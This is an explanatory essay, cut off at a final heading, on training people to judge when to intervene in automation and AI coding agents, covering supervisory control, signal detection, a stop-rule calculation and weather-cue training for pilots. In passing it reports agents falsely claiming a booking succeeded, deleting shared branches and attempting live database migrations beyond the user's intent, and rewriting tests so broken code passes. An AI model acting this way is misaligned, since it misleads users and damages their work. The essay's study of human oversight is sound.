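# Training people to know when to intervene in automated systems and AI agents

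## What supervisors of automation do and why intervening is hard

Supervisory control is the human work of starting, watching and adjusting a process that a machine otherwise runs by itself. Engineers use the term for aircraft, ships, power stations, chemical plants and factory robots. They took it from management, where a manager gives staff general directions, and the staff work out the details and report back a summary. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, describes the same arrangement with a computer in place of the staff.

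A supervisor is the person who oversees the automation, such as a reactor operator, air traffic controller or software engineer. Supervisors intervene when they stop the automation, redirect it or take over from it, including when they pause it to ask a question. Much of the difficulty is in deciding when to intervene, since a late intervention may come after the damage is done and an early one may interrupt work that was going well.

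In the strict sense, supervisory control requires a machine that closes its own control loop, meaning it acts, senses the result and corrects itself without waiting for the person. A thermostat is a simple example. In the simplest case that Sheridan and Hennessy give, an elevator operator sees a passenger about to step in and intervenes by pressing the button that reverses the closing doors.

They divide the supervisor's work into five steps: planning what the machine should do, instructing it, monitoring it while making small adjustments, intervening where the automatic control is inadequate, and learning from the experience to plan better. These steps run at different speeds. Small adjustments continue throughout monitoring, an intervention usually leads to new instructions, and learning informs planning only over long intervals. A supervisor whose automation seldom fails therefore gets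 few chances to learn from interventions, which is one reason to consider training.

As automation takes over more of the routine work, the supervisor's job shrinks towards the middle of that cycle. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2017) quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who saw two kinds of task left for the operator of an automated system, monitoring it and taking over from it. Besides alertness, taking over requires enough understanding to recognise that something has to be done and enough control to do it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in its framework for human oversight of AI. It also warns that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. Training can supply the understanding, but it cannot add controls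 that the designers left out, such as a stop button.

### A control room, an air traffic sector and a coding agent

In the nuclear power stations Sheridan and Hennessy describe, electronic safeguards such as high-pressure coolant injection respond automatically to the most extreme abnormalities, and operators then take the follow-up actions. Operators handle less threatening failures entirely themselves, so they get the faults that leave some room for judgment. At the time of the workshop, engineers thought people were far better than computers at handling circumstances outside the routine, partly because nobody could write down the equations for the plant in those circumstances or say exactly what good control would be.

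The first meaning of "cannot fully predict" is that the physical process is uncertain. An operator who sees a pressure falling has instruments, a rough mental model of the plant and some experience of similar episodes, but whether the pressure will level off or keep falling may depend on something no instrument shows.

The automation itself adds a second kind of unpredictability to the control room, because its logic may be definite but hidden from the supervisor. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) cites power plant operators who generally avoided the higher levels of automation because they "don't know what it is doing." When a system behaves differently from what its operator expects, researchers call it an automation surprise. One example is the crash at Mont Sainte-Odile in France. The pilots had selected the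 wrong unit for their descent, so the aircraft descended much more steeply than they intended. According to the paper, the selection button showed the unit but the display did not. The autopilot followed its settings, and a pilot who knew those settings could have predicted the steep descent.

An air traffic controller, alone or in a small team, keeps aircraft safely apart within a block of airspace called a sector. The controller watches the aircraft's positions, looks for conflicts (pairs of aircraft on course to come too close) and tells pilots to change heading, altitude or speed. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of research on automation that explains itself, includes an experiment in which participants played the controller. The automation proposed ways to resolve conflicts, and participants accepted or rejected each proposal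 based on how they saw the situation.

The controller's uncertainty comes largely from other people's decisions. The controller can easily work out where two aircraft will be in five minutes if both carry on as they are. But one pilot may begin a turn later than expected or ask for a detour around a storm, and the controller of a neighbouring sector may send over an aircraft at an inconvenient altitude. These people are reacting to things the controller may not see. Some are also about to solve the problem without help, so the controller has to judge whether a conflict will remain once everyone has acted.

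The third supervisor oversees an AI agent, an AI system that pursues a task through many actions of its own, such as running commands or editing files. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, similarly defines agents by the tools that let them take actions. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a broken login page. The agent reads the relevant files, changes some code, runs the tests, reads the error messages and changes the code again. Because it acts on the results of its own actions, it fits the strict 1984 definition of supervisory control rather well.

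The programmer can follow all this in the trace, which records the agent's actions, their results and any reasoning it wrote down. The trace is good evidence of what the agent did, but its closing message is weaker evidence of what the agent achieved. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, separates the trace from the outcome for this reason. For example, an agent may finish by reporting that a flight is booked when the database holds no reservation.

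Many coding agents also have permission prompts, which hold up an action until the supervisor allows or refuses it. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, describes a manual mode in which a prompt appears before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the actions in place of the person. Interactive terminal sessions now start in auto mode by default, though Anthropic says the mode does not guarantee safety.

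A prompt shows the supervisor when a decision is needed and pauses the action until they make it. Without prompts, the supervisor has to notice when a decision is needed while the agent keeps working. An older scale of automation by Sheridan and Verplank, reproduced in *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024), has a level similar to each mode. At level five, the computer acts if the human approves. At level six, it chooses an action and tells the human "in plenty of time to stop it." An agent running without prompts may not leave the supervisor that much time.

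AI agents are unpredictable in a different way, because the programmer states a goal and nobody writes out the steps towards it. The same request can also lead to different actions on different runs. In a March 2026 post, Anthropic listed some incidents from its internal log. One agent deleted remote branches (shared copies of lines of work on a program) after misinterpreting an instruction, and another attempted to run migrations, which change how a database is organised, on a database in live use. Anthropic attributed these incidents to overeager models that took initiative in ways the user had not intended. Programmers delete branches and migrate databases every week. These actions were errors because they did not match what the user wanted, so a supervisor cannot catch such errors just by knowing which commands look dangerous.

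Tsamados and colleagues doubt that supervisory control suits systems built on large general-purpose AI models. They argue that it assumes a fairly settled division of tasks, whereas people steer these systems through a running exchange of instructions, and the systems behave less predictably than older automation. They would rather treat the person and the machine as a team. Their argument seems a fair objection to fixed lists of who does what, and the line between instructing an agent and intervening in its work is certainly blurry. But a person working in a team with an AI system still has to decide when to interrupt it.

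### How supervisors lose their grip on the process

The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty people have taking over from automation after only watching it for a while. In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris attribute it to a possible loss of skill and awareness, which they trace in part to the shift from active to passive handling of information. They automated a navigation task and then made the automation fail. Low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept over the task.

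This awareness is called situation awareness, and it has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Losing the first level undermines the other two. Gouraud and colleagues describe an Eastern Airlines crash in which the crew were so occupied with a cockpit light that they did not notice the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending. They also cite a study in which air traffic controllers who passively watched recorded traffic were poor at detecting conflicts, so even for experienced professionals, watching is not equivalent to doing the task.

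Complacency means checking automation less than its reliability and the stakes warrant, so a supervisor who seldom checks a very reliable system when little is at stake may be using attention sensibly. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency arises in both experts and novices when their manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention.

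Automation bias is the habit of relying on an automated system's output instead of searching for information oneself. It can lead to omission errors, in which the supervisor misses a problem because the automation raised no alarm, as when a controller overlooks a conflict that the warning software failed to flag. It can also lead to commission errors, in which the supervisor follows wrong advice from the automation, such as accepting a proposed turn that creates a new conflict. Parasuraman and Manzey found both types of error in individuals and teams using imperfect decision aids. They regard complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both.

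Trusting automation too little also causes problems. Sheridan and Hennessy noted that a supervisor's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. An operator who distrusts a sound system can spend a great deal of time checking its low-level functions, which in a busy control room leaves less time for other work. Past a certain point, the operator will prefer to do the job by hand.

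### Why intervening more often is not the same as intervening better

A supervisor who halts an AI agent at every step stops every harmful action, so a manager who counted only harmful actions would give them a perfect score. Yet the supervisor may be unable to tell harmful actions from harmless ones. To find out, the manager would also have to count how many harmless actions the supervisor halted.

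Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates two things that the perfect score combines. Sensitivity is how well a supervisor distinguishes cases that need intervention from cases that do not. The response threshold is how much evidence the supervisor requires before intervening. Because good runs sometimes look alarming and bad ones sometimes look normal, an imperfect supervisor will make mistakes at any threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real problems but also interrupts more work that was fine.

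The entry on the theory in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science works through an example with two people who try to tell faces they have seen before from new ones. The first correctly recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly "recognises" 16% of the new. The second gets 98% of the old faces and wrongly accepts half of the new. Scored by the share of correct answers, the first person wins by 84% to 74%. In the theory's standard form their sensitivity is identical, and the second person just says yes on weaker evidence. (This relies on an assumption about how the evidence varies from case to case, and the calculation belongs with the measurement of skill.)

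If the old and new faces were faulty and sound agent runs, the second person would be a supervisor who lets almost no fault through but halts half of the sound runs. Whether that is a bad way to supervise depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. It could be reasonable for an agent with access to a hospital's live database. If the agent only tidies draft notes, the halts would be a nuisance, and the supervisor would probably soon stop reading the prompts.

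*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the same distinction to people who look for errors in AI output. Its argument is conceptual, with examples of how features of the task, the system and the person could affect either quantity. It also extends the distinction to unfair outputs, where someone must choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count hits or misses. A similar problem arises with agents whenever two competent programmers would disagree about whether an action needed stopping.

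The distinction between threshold and sensitivity matters when judging whether training has worked. If people intervene more often after a course, their threshold has changed, which may be useful if they used to intervene too rarely. Their sensitivity has improved only if they have become better at telling cases that need intervention from those that don't. Supervising also differs from a face test, which asks for one answer about one picture, because a supervisor watches evidence build up and can always wait for more, though by then intervening may no longer help.

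## Acting early or waiting for more evidence

As two aircraft converge, an air traffic controller who waits becomes more certain that neither pilot is about to turn, but the turn needed to keep them apart gets sharper.

Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, describe a case from a 1976 report on Hoogovens, a Dutch steelworks. Supervisors of newly installed process controls could see little of what the automation was doing, and the complexity of the process hid the sources of faults. The automation also compensated for some anomalies by itself, and supervisors could not tell how a manual correction would interfere with that, so they frequently left anomalies to escalate. They seem to have known that something was wrong, but they had no good way to judge whether the automation was already handling it.

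### Anomalies and exceptions

Dekker and Woods distinguish anomalies from exceptions. An anomaly is a departure from what is normal or expected in the supervised process. An exception is a judgment that the automation, or whoever else is in charge, is not handling the situation well or will not. For example, two aircraft on course to pass too close are an anomaly. There is probably no exception if one crew has already begun to climb out of the way, but there is one if each crew is waiting for the other to move.

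A failing test is an anomaly, but it is usually not a reason to intervene, because a coding agent may go through dozens of them on the way to a working program. Intervention is warranted if the agent starts rewriting the test so that the broken code will pass.

Instruments can measure many anomalies, but identifying an exception involves forecasting what other people or machines will do. Designers have often avoided the need for this forecast by fixing the triggers in advance, such as a minimum distance between aircraft or a maximum density of traffic. This approach comes from a theory of factory management called management by exception. In 1911 Frederick Taylor, an American engineer, advised that an assistant should first go through the reports and mark every departure from past averages, so that the manager could see the state of the factory in a few minutes. Computers later took over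 the assistant's job. Dekker and Woods object that good supervisors go and look at how others are coping instead of waiting for reports.

### A radio failure in an airspace that did not exist

In the 1990s, US aviation planners proposed "free flight", in which pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other traffic. Controllers would step in only when crews could not resolve a conflict or the airspace became too busy. Nobody could observe controllers doing this job because it did not exist yet.

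Dekker and Woods therefore worked with aviation experts to devise "future incidents", failures that could happen under the proposed rules, and asked working practitioners to deal with them. The study they describe in detail had six participants: four active controllers with nearly 14 years' experience on average, an airline pilot with 32 years and a flight dispatcher with ten. The participants studied mock pages from future handbooks and then gathered round a static picture of a radar display. They had no time limit, and they drew the aircraft's possible movements on the picture and argued aloud while the researchers filmed them.

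In the incident, two streams of traffic were crossing when one aircraft signalled that its radio had failed. It had just reported starting a climb, and then its altitude reporting failed too, so nobody knew how high it was. Nobody knew where it was going either. One controller expected it to head for the nearest suitable airport, another thought it would fly to its planned approach and hold there, and the pilot doubted that. The group treated the procedures for radio failure as a weak guide to what this crew would do.

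The first proposal was to take direct control of all the incoming rush-hour traffic and keep the aircraft five miles apart. "It would be a mad scramble," one participant objected, and another thought five miles might be twice the distance needed. Someone then suggested that every aircraft announce its manoeuvres beforehand, but this would have flooded a busy controller with messages. Controlling only the leading aircraft seemed more manageable until the group realised that those behind could still manoeuvre into them. A general warning would have given pilots little information, since nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. One controller then asked, "Since we don't have all the parameters, do we have to do anything?" The group never agreed on an intervention and left the matter to the pilots.

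The controllers had to choose when to intervene, how many aircraft to include and how much authority to take from each, and each choice affected the others. An early intervention had to be broad because nobody yet knew which aircraft the problem would affect. It created more work for the controller, reduced traffic through the airspace and met resistance from pilots who saw no reason for the restriction. A late intervention could control only a few aircraft, though in detail, and left them mixed with others whose pilots still flew as they chose. Dekker and Woods call this a double bind because intervening early is hard to justify, but waiting makes the intervention hard to carry out.

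The study had six people discuss a still picture, so it cannot establish how often controllers would act too late in practice. It does show which obstacles experienced people foresee, and the three choices depended on each other in the same way in other incidents from the series, including thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure. Dekker and Woods accept that practice might help a little, but they say the dilemma "cannot be erased by training or experience." They seem right about the trade-off, since no course can supply evidence that does not exist yet. Their claim is less convincing as a judgment of how much training can help, because people might still learn to read the available evidence sooner or to choose a less disruptive intervention.

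Supervisors may even learn the wrong lesson from experience. Based on conversations with practitioners, Dekker and Woods expect that a late intervention will often end in a close call, after which the supervisor starts to step in early. But stepping in early stops any problem before it develops, so the supervisor never finds out whether it was necessary and may drift back to waiting. Someone who stops an AI agent at a suspicious command has the same difficulty. In a training exercise, the instructor can let a copy of the run continue to show what would have happened.

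### What an alarm can and cannot settle

If a machine decides when the supervisor should step in, its alarm can still come too late or too early, according to Dekker and Woods. With a high threshold, the alarm sounds when the situation is already deteriorating, and the supervisor has to take over in the middle of it. With a low threshold, it sounds before anyone can tell whether the problem is real, and it doesn't take into account what the supervisor knows about the wider situation. In both cases, the system is fully automatic until the alarm sounds and fully manual afterwards.

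They prefer automation that keeps reporting how much effort it needs to stay on target. The supervisor could then ask about a difficulty while it was still small, and perhaps never have to take over. Controllers can partly address the problem themselves by leaving a safety margin between aircraft, which gives them more time but uses some airspace.

Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018) tested a modest version of continuous reporting in *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*. Their 22 students supervised a simulated system that uses thrusters to hold a ship in place. They watched nine values, such as wind strength and thruster power, with or without an aid that pointed out significant changes. The aid helped students recover their awareness of the situation after an interruption, but it raised their workload when nothing had interrupted them.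 Continuous reporting therefore also has a drawback, at least for someone who is already paying attention.

### A simple rule for when to stop

Suppose that stopping an AI agent, reading the trace and restarting the work takes 10 minutes, while a failure that nobody catches takes 100 minutes to repair. Suppose also that agents that get into trouble recover on their own 40% of the time.

If the probability that the run is in trouble is *p*, letting the agent continue loses an average of *p* × 0.6 × 100, or 60*p*, minutes. Stopping it loses 10 minutes. The supervisor should therefore stop the agent when 60*p* is greater than 10, or when *p* exceeds about 17%.

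Cues move *p* up or down, and the arithmetic is simplest in odds. Suppose 5% of runs are in trouble, so the odds are 5 to 95. The agent then edits a file unrelated to its task, which is three times as likely in a troubled run as in a sound one. This triples the odds to 15 to 95, and the probability becomes 15/110, or about 14%. The expected loss from carrying on is 8.2 minutes, so the supervisor waits. Next the agent repeats a command that has already failed twice. If this cue is independent of the first and just as strong, the odds rise to 45 to 95 and the probability to about 32%. The expected loss rises to 19 minutes, so the supervisor stops the agent.

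Two-thirds of the stops made at that point will turn out to be unnecessary, but stopping is still the right decision. A manager who reprimands people for every unnecessary stop teaches them to wait too long.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Stopping always prevents the failure, and it costs 10 minutes whether or not anything was wrong.
- Minutes are an adequate measure of the harm, which they would not be for a leaked password.
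- The 40% chance of recovery stays the same whatever cues have appeared.
- The cues are independent within troubled runs and within sound ones. If a slow network caused both, the second would add little, and the probability might stay near 14%.
- The supervisor knows the starting rate and the strength of the cues, which takes records of past runs or some honest guessing.

The threshold depends heavily on how often troubled agents recover. If they recovered 80% of the time, the threshold would be 50% and even two cues would not justify a stop. If they never recovered, the threshold would be 10% and the first cue would be enough.

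Cheaper interventions change the answer as well. Suppose a question to the agent takes two minutes and reliably reveals whether the run is in trouble, after which the supervisor stops only the bad runs. Asking then beats leaving the agent alone whenever *p* is above 4%, so it would be worth asking once even before the first cue. (An agent's answer is seldom that reliable, and asking at every step would soon use up the savings.)

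So far the supervisor has been choosing between stopping now and never stopping, but can usually also wait for the next cue and then decide. Suppose the second cue appears in 60% of troubled runs and 20% of sound ones, so that it remains three times as likely in a troubled run. After the first cue, there is about a 25% chance that the second will follow, in which case the supervisor stops and loses 10 minutes. Otherwise the probability of trouble falls to about 7%, and letting the agent run loses 4.4 minutes on average. The average loss from waiting is therefore 5.8 minutes, which is less than from stopping now or never stopping.

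But this supposes that a troubled agent does no harm while the supervisor waits. If it is overwriting shared files, some of the damage will remain even if the supervisor stops it later or it recovers. Adding that damage to the costs already counted gives these averages, in minutes:

| Lasting damage during the wait, if the run is in trouble | Stop now | Wait for the second cue, then decide | Never stop |
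|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5.8 | 8.2 |
| 15 minutes | 10 | 7.9 | 10.2 |
| 30 minutes | 10 | 9.9 | 12.3 |
| 60 minutes | 10 | 14.0 | 16.4 |

If waiting would allow more than about 31 minutes of damage, the supervisor should stop the agent on the first cue, even though the probability of trouble is still only 14%. That is below the 17% threshold, but the threshold applies only when delay is harmless and no more evidence is coming. Some systems also do better when the human holds back for a while, so waiting has a benefit there apart from any evidence it brings.

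### What people do when they can wait

People rarely calculate any of this. Moray, Hiskes and colleagues complained in *Trust and Human Intervention in Automated Systems* that there was little quantitative modelling of what makes people intervene. In the 1990s José Kerstholt, a researcher at the Dutch institute TNO, studied the question with a deliberately simple task. Students looked after a simulated athlete whose fitness appeared as a line on a screen. Sometimes the line fell. Some falls had a physical cause and ended in collapse unless the student gave the right treatment, such as water or rest. Others reversed by themselves. The student could wait, ask for information or treat the athlete.

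*Decision making in a dynamic task environment* (Kerstholt, 1992) varied how fast the line fell. The line took 200 seconds to fall from full fitness to collapse at the slowest speed and 50 seconds at the fastest. As the speed increased, the share of cases that students handled correctly dropped from 95% to 78% in one experiment and from 97% to 76% in another, each with 20 students. Most collapses happened because students started asking for information too late.

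In the first experiment, which offered a bonus for saving time, students began asking for information at about the same fitness level whatever the speed. They waited for the same amount of evidence even when that left them a quarter of the time to act. In the second experiment, they paid real money for information and collapses. They started asking earlier under time pressure, but still not early enough. At the fastest speed they lost an average of 1.18 guilders per case. Kerstholt calculated that checking at fixed, earlier points would have cost them 0.17 guilders. The students never saw their earnings during the task, so they had little chance of discovering this.

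Students also waited longer when the athlete recovered unaided more often. In Kerstholt (1994), *Decision making in a dynamic situation*, 30 students faced declines that reversed by themselves in 25%, 50% or 75% of cases, depending on the group, and Kerstholt told them the odds. Among the declines that needed treatment, the share ending in collapse rose from 10% to 17% to 31% as unaided recovery became more common.

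Some of that waiting was sensible, because it saved students from paying for information about declines that would soon reverse. But the students who saw the most false alarms also took longer to act on the information they bought and drew worse conclusions from it. Saving money cannot explain either effect, and Kerstholt suspected boredom. If an AI agent usually recovers on its own, its supervisor has good reason to raise the threshold for stepping in, but may also become slower and less careful once that threshold is reached.

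The findings on speed are less consistent. Kerstholt (1995), also titled *Decision making in a dynamic situation*, compared students' choices on this task with those of an optimal mathematical model. Contrary to the model, the students adjusted how much they intervened to the rate of false alarms but not to time pressure. Yet students in the second 1992 experiment asked their first question earlier when the line fell faster. People can evidently take speed into account, but they do not do so reliably.

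### What practice changed

*Learning effects on strategy selection in a dynamic task environment* (Kerstholt, 1994) tested whether practice would lead people to a better strategy. All 40 students first learned which symptoms went with which causes. Half then practised the full task for 15 minutes without seeing their earnings, while the other half practised for 30 minutes and could see a running total.

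Earlier computer simulations had compared the possible strategies and found that the best was to let fitness fall to 50 and then try the treatments one after another, without asking about symptoms. A treatment cost one guilder and its effect showed on the graph, so trying one was often a better test than asking.

Longer practice did not lead students to this strategy or change how long they waited. Students who practiced longer acted first in 53% of cases, compared with 47% in the group with less practice, a difference well within chance. But they finished with more money, 97 guilders against 84, because they asked more useful questions, reached decisions faster and saved more athletes. The two groups differed in both practice time and feedback, so it is unclear from this experiment which of these helped.

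Kerstholt concluded that practice without any instruction in how to approach the task does not produce the best strategy. Trainees may therefore become quicker and more accurate at a method they should have dropped. *The effect of information costs on strategy selection in dynamic tasks* (1996) found that students shifted towards acting first when information cost more, but still diagnosed first in some conditions where acting would have produced better results. A reversible action that takes few resources can be a way of gathering evidence, and people tend to overlook it. This does not justify supervisors acting before they understand the problem in general, because a wrong treatment did the athlete no harm, whereas a wrong correction to a database might do a lot.

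Diagnosing one fault can also lead people to neglect others. In *The effect of a priori probability and complexity on decision making* (Kerstholt, Passenier and colleagues, 1996), participants supervised four subsystems of a ship. While diagnosing a fault in one, they generally stopped monitoring the rest. They could have stabilised a second fault first to gain time to diagnose both, but they tended not to interrupt the diagnosis they had begun. The researchers call this cognitive lockup. In *Fault management in supervisory control*, a later study with 39 maritime students, participants again tended to deal with faults one at a time, and false alarms made them slower to solve real faults. Someone running several coding agents could avoid part of this problem by pausing a second suspicious agent before going back to the first.

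### Trust, self-confidence and taking over by hand

The students looked after Kerstholt's athlete without any automation, so they never had to ask whether it would do the job better than they would. A series of experiments on a simulated pasteurisation plant addressed that question. Operators could leave the plant's controllers on automatic or run them by hand, and they rated how much they trusted the automation.

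Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, ran four such experiments. Operators' trust changed as faults came and went, and each fault affected trust over several trials. Trust alone did not explain who took over, so Lee also included operators' confidence in their own manual control and their personal leaning towards manual or automatic control, which matched their general attitude to automation. A statistical model using these factors explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three automatic controllers. These figures are high, but they measure how well the model fitted these operators, which is easier than predicting what a new operator will do. Operators also checked a controller more often when they did not trust it.

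Muir and Moray (1996) found in two process control experiments, reported in *Trust in automation. Part II*, that trust in automation depended mainly on how competent it seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance.

A later study did not replicate part of that work. Muir and Moray reported that trust grows out of faith first, then dependability and finally predictability. In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the procedure with undergraduates and did not find faith to be the best predictor of trust. FORRT, a project that catalogues replications, lists the attempt as failed. This result concerns how trust develops and does not directly test the earlier finding about who takes over, which came from separate experiments.

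Supervisors' confidence in their own ability is a legitimate factor in the decision, provided it is accurate. The worked example assumed that intervening always prevents the failure. If the supervisor instead takes over the task by hand and fails three times in ten, losing the full 100 minutes each time, the threshold doubles from 17% to 33%, because a takeover rescues fewer of the bad runs. A programmer who could not repair the code alone therefore has some reason to let the agent keep trying. This doesn't justify leaving the agent running while it damages something, because stopping it takes much less skill than finishing its work.

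## Teaching people to recognise warning cues

Supervisors can weigh a cue only if they notice it and know roughly what it means. The worked example assumed both by giving the supervisor each cue and its strength. Cue-based training tries to teach people which features to look for, usually through pictures or recordings, and has them practise deciding when those features call for action.

Much of the research concerns private pilots and bad weather. Pilots who fly by looking out of the window, under visual flight rules, have to stay out of cloud. Those who carry on into it can lose sight of the horizon and then control of the aircraft. *Silver Linings, Silver Bullets, and Other Fictions*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reports 180 US accidents linked to cloud or poor visibility in private and other non-airline flying between 2014 and 2023. More than 82% of them were fatal,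 and 268 people died.

Weather flying is a model for the skill because the problem of timing is similar. The evidence builds gradually, turning back early may waste a trip, and turning back late may not work. However, the pilot is flying rather than supervising automation, and no machine is working on the weather, so there is no exception to judge in Dekker and Woods's sense.

### How a cue-based course works

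A course designer first has to find out which cues experienced people watch for. In 2025, researchers at Iowa State University did this for weather by interviewing seven proficient pilots, six of them flight instructors, who averaged 4,257 flight hours. According to *The Three-Cue Rule* (Wood, 2026), a report for General Aviation News, the pilots watched for a fading horizon, lowering cloud, building or darkening clouds, shrinking clearance above the ground, abrupt wind shifts, and an air temperature within about 4°C of the dew point, when fog becomes likely. They used weather displays mainly to confirm what they saw outside, because a radar picture can be 20 minutes old.

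The designer then needs examples and a way to mark people's answers. WeatherWise, a free computer course that Hunter, Wiggins and O'Hare developed for the FAA, shows how this can work. The course takes about 20 minutes and needs no instructor. *The Effects of Weather Recognition Training on General Aviation Pilot Situation Assessment* (Kim, 2011) describes it in detail.

Trainees first look at pictures and say whether the weather in each is good enough for visual flight. They see their total score but not which answers were wrong, which is meant to make them realise how unsure they are of the boundary. The course then explains seven cues: cloud base, visibility, cloud colour, cloud density, cloud type, rain showers and clearance above the terrain. Trainees look for these cues in a picture, then learn which were there and what the right decision was.

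Next, the pilots study an accident and pick out the factors that may have led to it. They also choose one of three airports to divert to and explain their choice. Finally, they watch video clips of a flight in Australia that sets off in good weather and passes through five stages. They have to pick the stage at which to divert and an airport to divert to. The program marks the timing and the choice of airport separately, each out of 100, and pilots need at least 80 on each.

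Because trainees are marked on timing, they learn more than how to identify clouds. They practise judging when the weather has deteriorated enough to turn back, and they find out whether they were right. Pilots who turn back in real flying seldom get that feedback.

### What WeatherWise changed

Wiggins and O'Hare (2003), in *Weatherwise*, evaluated the course with 66 pilots in two groups. According to Kim, all of them had less than 150 hours of cross-country experience. Pilots who took the course were more likely to report using the cues, but this is weak evidence by itself because the course had just told them the cues were important.

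Their performance is more informative. Trained pilots tended to divert at or before the best point, and Wiggins and O'Hare cautiously concluded that cue-based training can make weather decisions more timely. But the test divided the flight into five stages, much like the last exercise in the course, so some of the improvement may have come from familiarity with the format.

Kim gave the course a harder test in a flight simulator. Half of the 40 pilots took WeatherWise, while the other half watched a video about fatigue. Each pilot then flew alone on a planned 132-nautical-mile route over rising ground from West Virginia into Virginia. As they flew, visibility fell from ten miles to one and the clouds steadily lowered.

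The trained pilots flew an average of 26.6 nautical miles into bad weather, compared with 41.3 for the others. The difference is about eight minutes of flying at the cruising speed of 110 knots. It is roughly 1.1 standard deviations, a large effect for such a short course.

Kim also measured how far each pilot's turning point was from the best one, as chosen by three expert pilots. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). A pilot who turns back much too soon flies few miles in bad weather but is still far from the best point, so a group can do better on one measure without doing better on the other. With only 40 pilots, Kim could easily have missed a real improvement in judgment. It is clear that trained pilots turned back earlier, but less clear that they chose a better moment.

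On the other measures, trained pilots estimated the height of the cloud base more accurately (p = 0.03), but they were no better at estimating visibility or classifying the weather. The two groups did not differ reliably in their attitudes to risk or their confidence in the decision to divert. Kim compared the groups on about ten measures, so the result for cloud height could well be due to chance. The difference in distance flown (p = 0.001) is much harder to attribute to chance.

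The simulator result also has limits. Thirty of the 40 pilots were qualified to fly in cloud, so most were not the pilots at greatest risk. The pilots also flew the simulator straight after the course, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted even a month.

Sawyer and Shappell (2009), in *Eye Tracking Analysis of the Effects of Experience and Training*, help to explain what the course was doing. They showed weather scenes to 60 people, including non-pilots and both low-time and high-time pilots, before and after WeatherWise. The course did not make any group's decisions more accurate. Every group became more inclined to say that the flight should not continue. (Everyone took the course, so part of this shift could have come from doing the test a second time.)

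In a separate analysis of 20 people's eye movements, Sawyer and Shappell found that after training, participants looked at the critical weather features sooner and needed fewer glances to decide. So the course seems to teach people where to look, but that may not tell them how dark a cloud has to be before they should turn round.

These results suggest that WeatherWise mainly lowers the response threshold, with little evidence so far that it improves sensitivity. A lower threshold could still save lives among pilots who tend to turn back too late. But an instructor might achieve the same thing in a few seconds by telling them to turn back sooner. Kim's comparison group watched a video about fatigue, so the experiment cannot show whether practising with cues added anything to a plain warning.

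Misreading the weather may also be only part of the problem. Kim cites Goh and Wiegmann's analysis of US accidents, in which about 76% of flights from visual conditions into cloud involved a deliberate decision to enter the bad weather. Kim also cites Australian records in which pilots became more likely to continue into cloud as they got closer to their destination. One explanation is the sunk cost effect, a reluctance to abandon something after putting time and money into it. Training with more pictures of clouds probably won't help much if pilots have read the cues correctly but badly want to get home.

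### Pilots who read cues well and kept flying

Researchers also study how well people already use cues, without training them. They call this cue utilisation and often measure it with a computer test called EXPERTise. *Identifying Diagnostic Experts* (2012) describes a version with four diagnostic tasks in which picking out the right features helps. This version was meant to distinguish real experts from people who are experienced but merely competent. In *An objective approach to identifying diagnostic expertise among power system controllers*, Loveday, Wiggins and colleagues (2013) used cue-based tasks to look for the same distinction among people who run electricity networks.

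Wiggins, Azar and colleagues (2014), in *Cue-utilisation typologies and pilots’ pre-flight and in-flight weather decision-making*, sorted 57 pilots into two groups, with greater and lesser cue utilisation. Twenty of these pilots then flew a simulated flight in which the weather gradually got worse. The pilots with greater cue utilisation were more likely to continue as planned, while the others were more likely to descend or divert.

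Perhaps the better cue readers discriminated well and could tell that the weather was still flyable, while the others made unnecessary detours.

Another possibility is that pilots who recognise everything they see become overconfident, feel in control and put off the decision to turn back. Two studies offer some indirect support, though neither measured cue utilisation. In Kim's simulator study, pilots with more than 500 hours of cross-country flying were more confident in their decisions than less experienced pilots. Kim also cites a study of 18 pilots by O'Hare, in which the more confident ones were willing to accept more risk. But experienced pilots may have good grounds for their confidence.

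A single flight through worsening weather cannot show whether pilots are overconfident or good at telling flyable weather from unflyable, because both kinds of pilot would carry on for a while. Researchers would need two flights that begin alike, one in which the weather stays flyable and one in which it does not. Pilots with good discrimination would complete the first and abandon the second, whereas overconfident pilots would continue in both. The weather in the 2014 flight deteriorated steadily, which counts somewhat against the explanation that pilots had good discrimination, though how much depends on how bad the weather was when they made their choice.

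This finding complicates the case for cue-based training but does not contradict the WeatherWise results. Kim compared pilots who took a course with pilots who did not, whereas Wiggins and colleagues compared pilots who already differed in cue utilisation and may also have differed in experience and confidence. Still, their result means employers should not assume that someone who scores well on a test of cues will also intervene in good time.

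### When a familiar pattern changes

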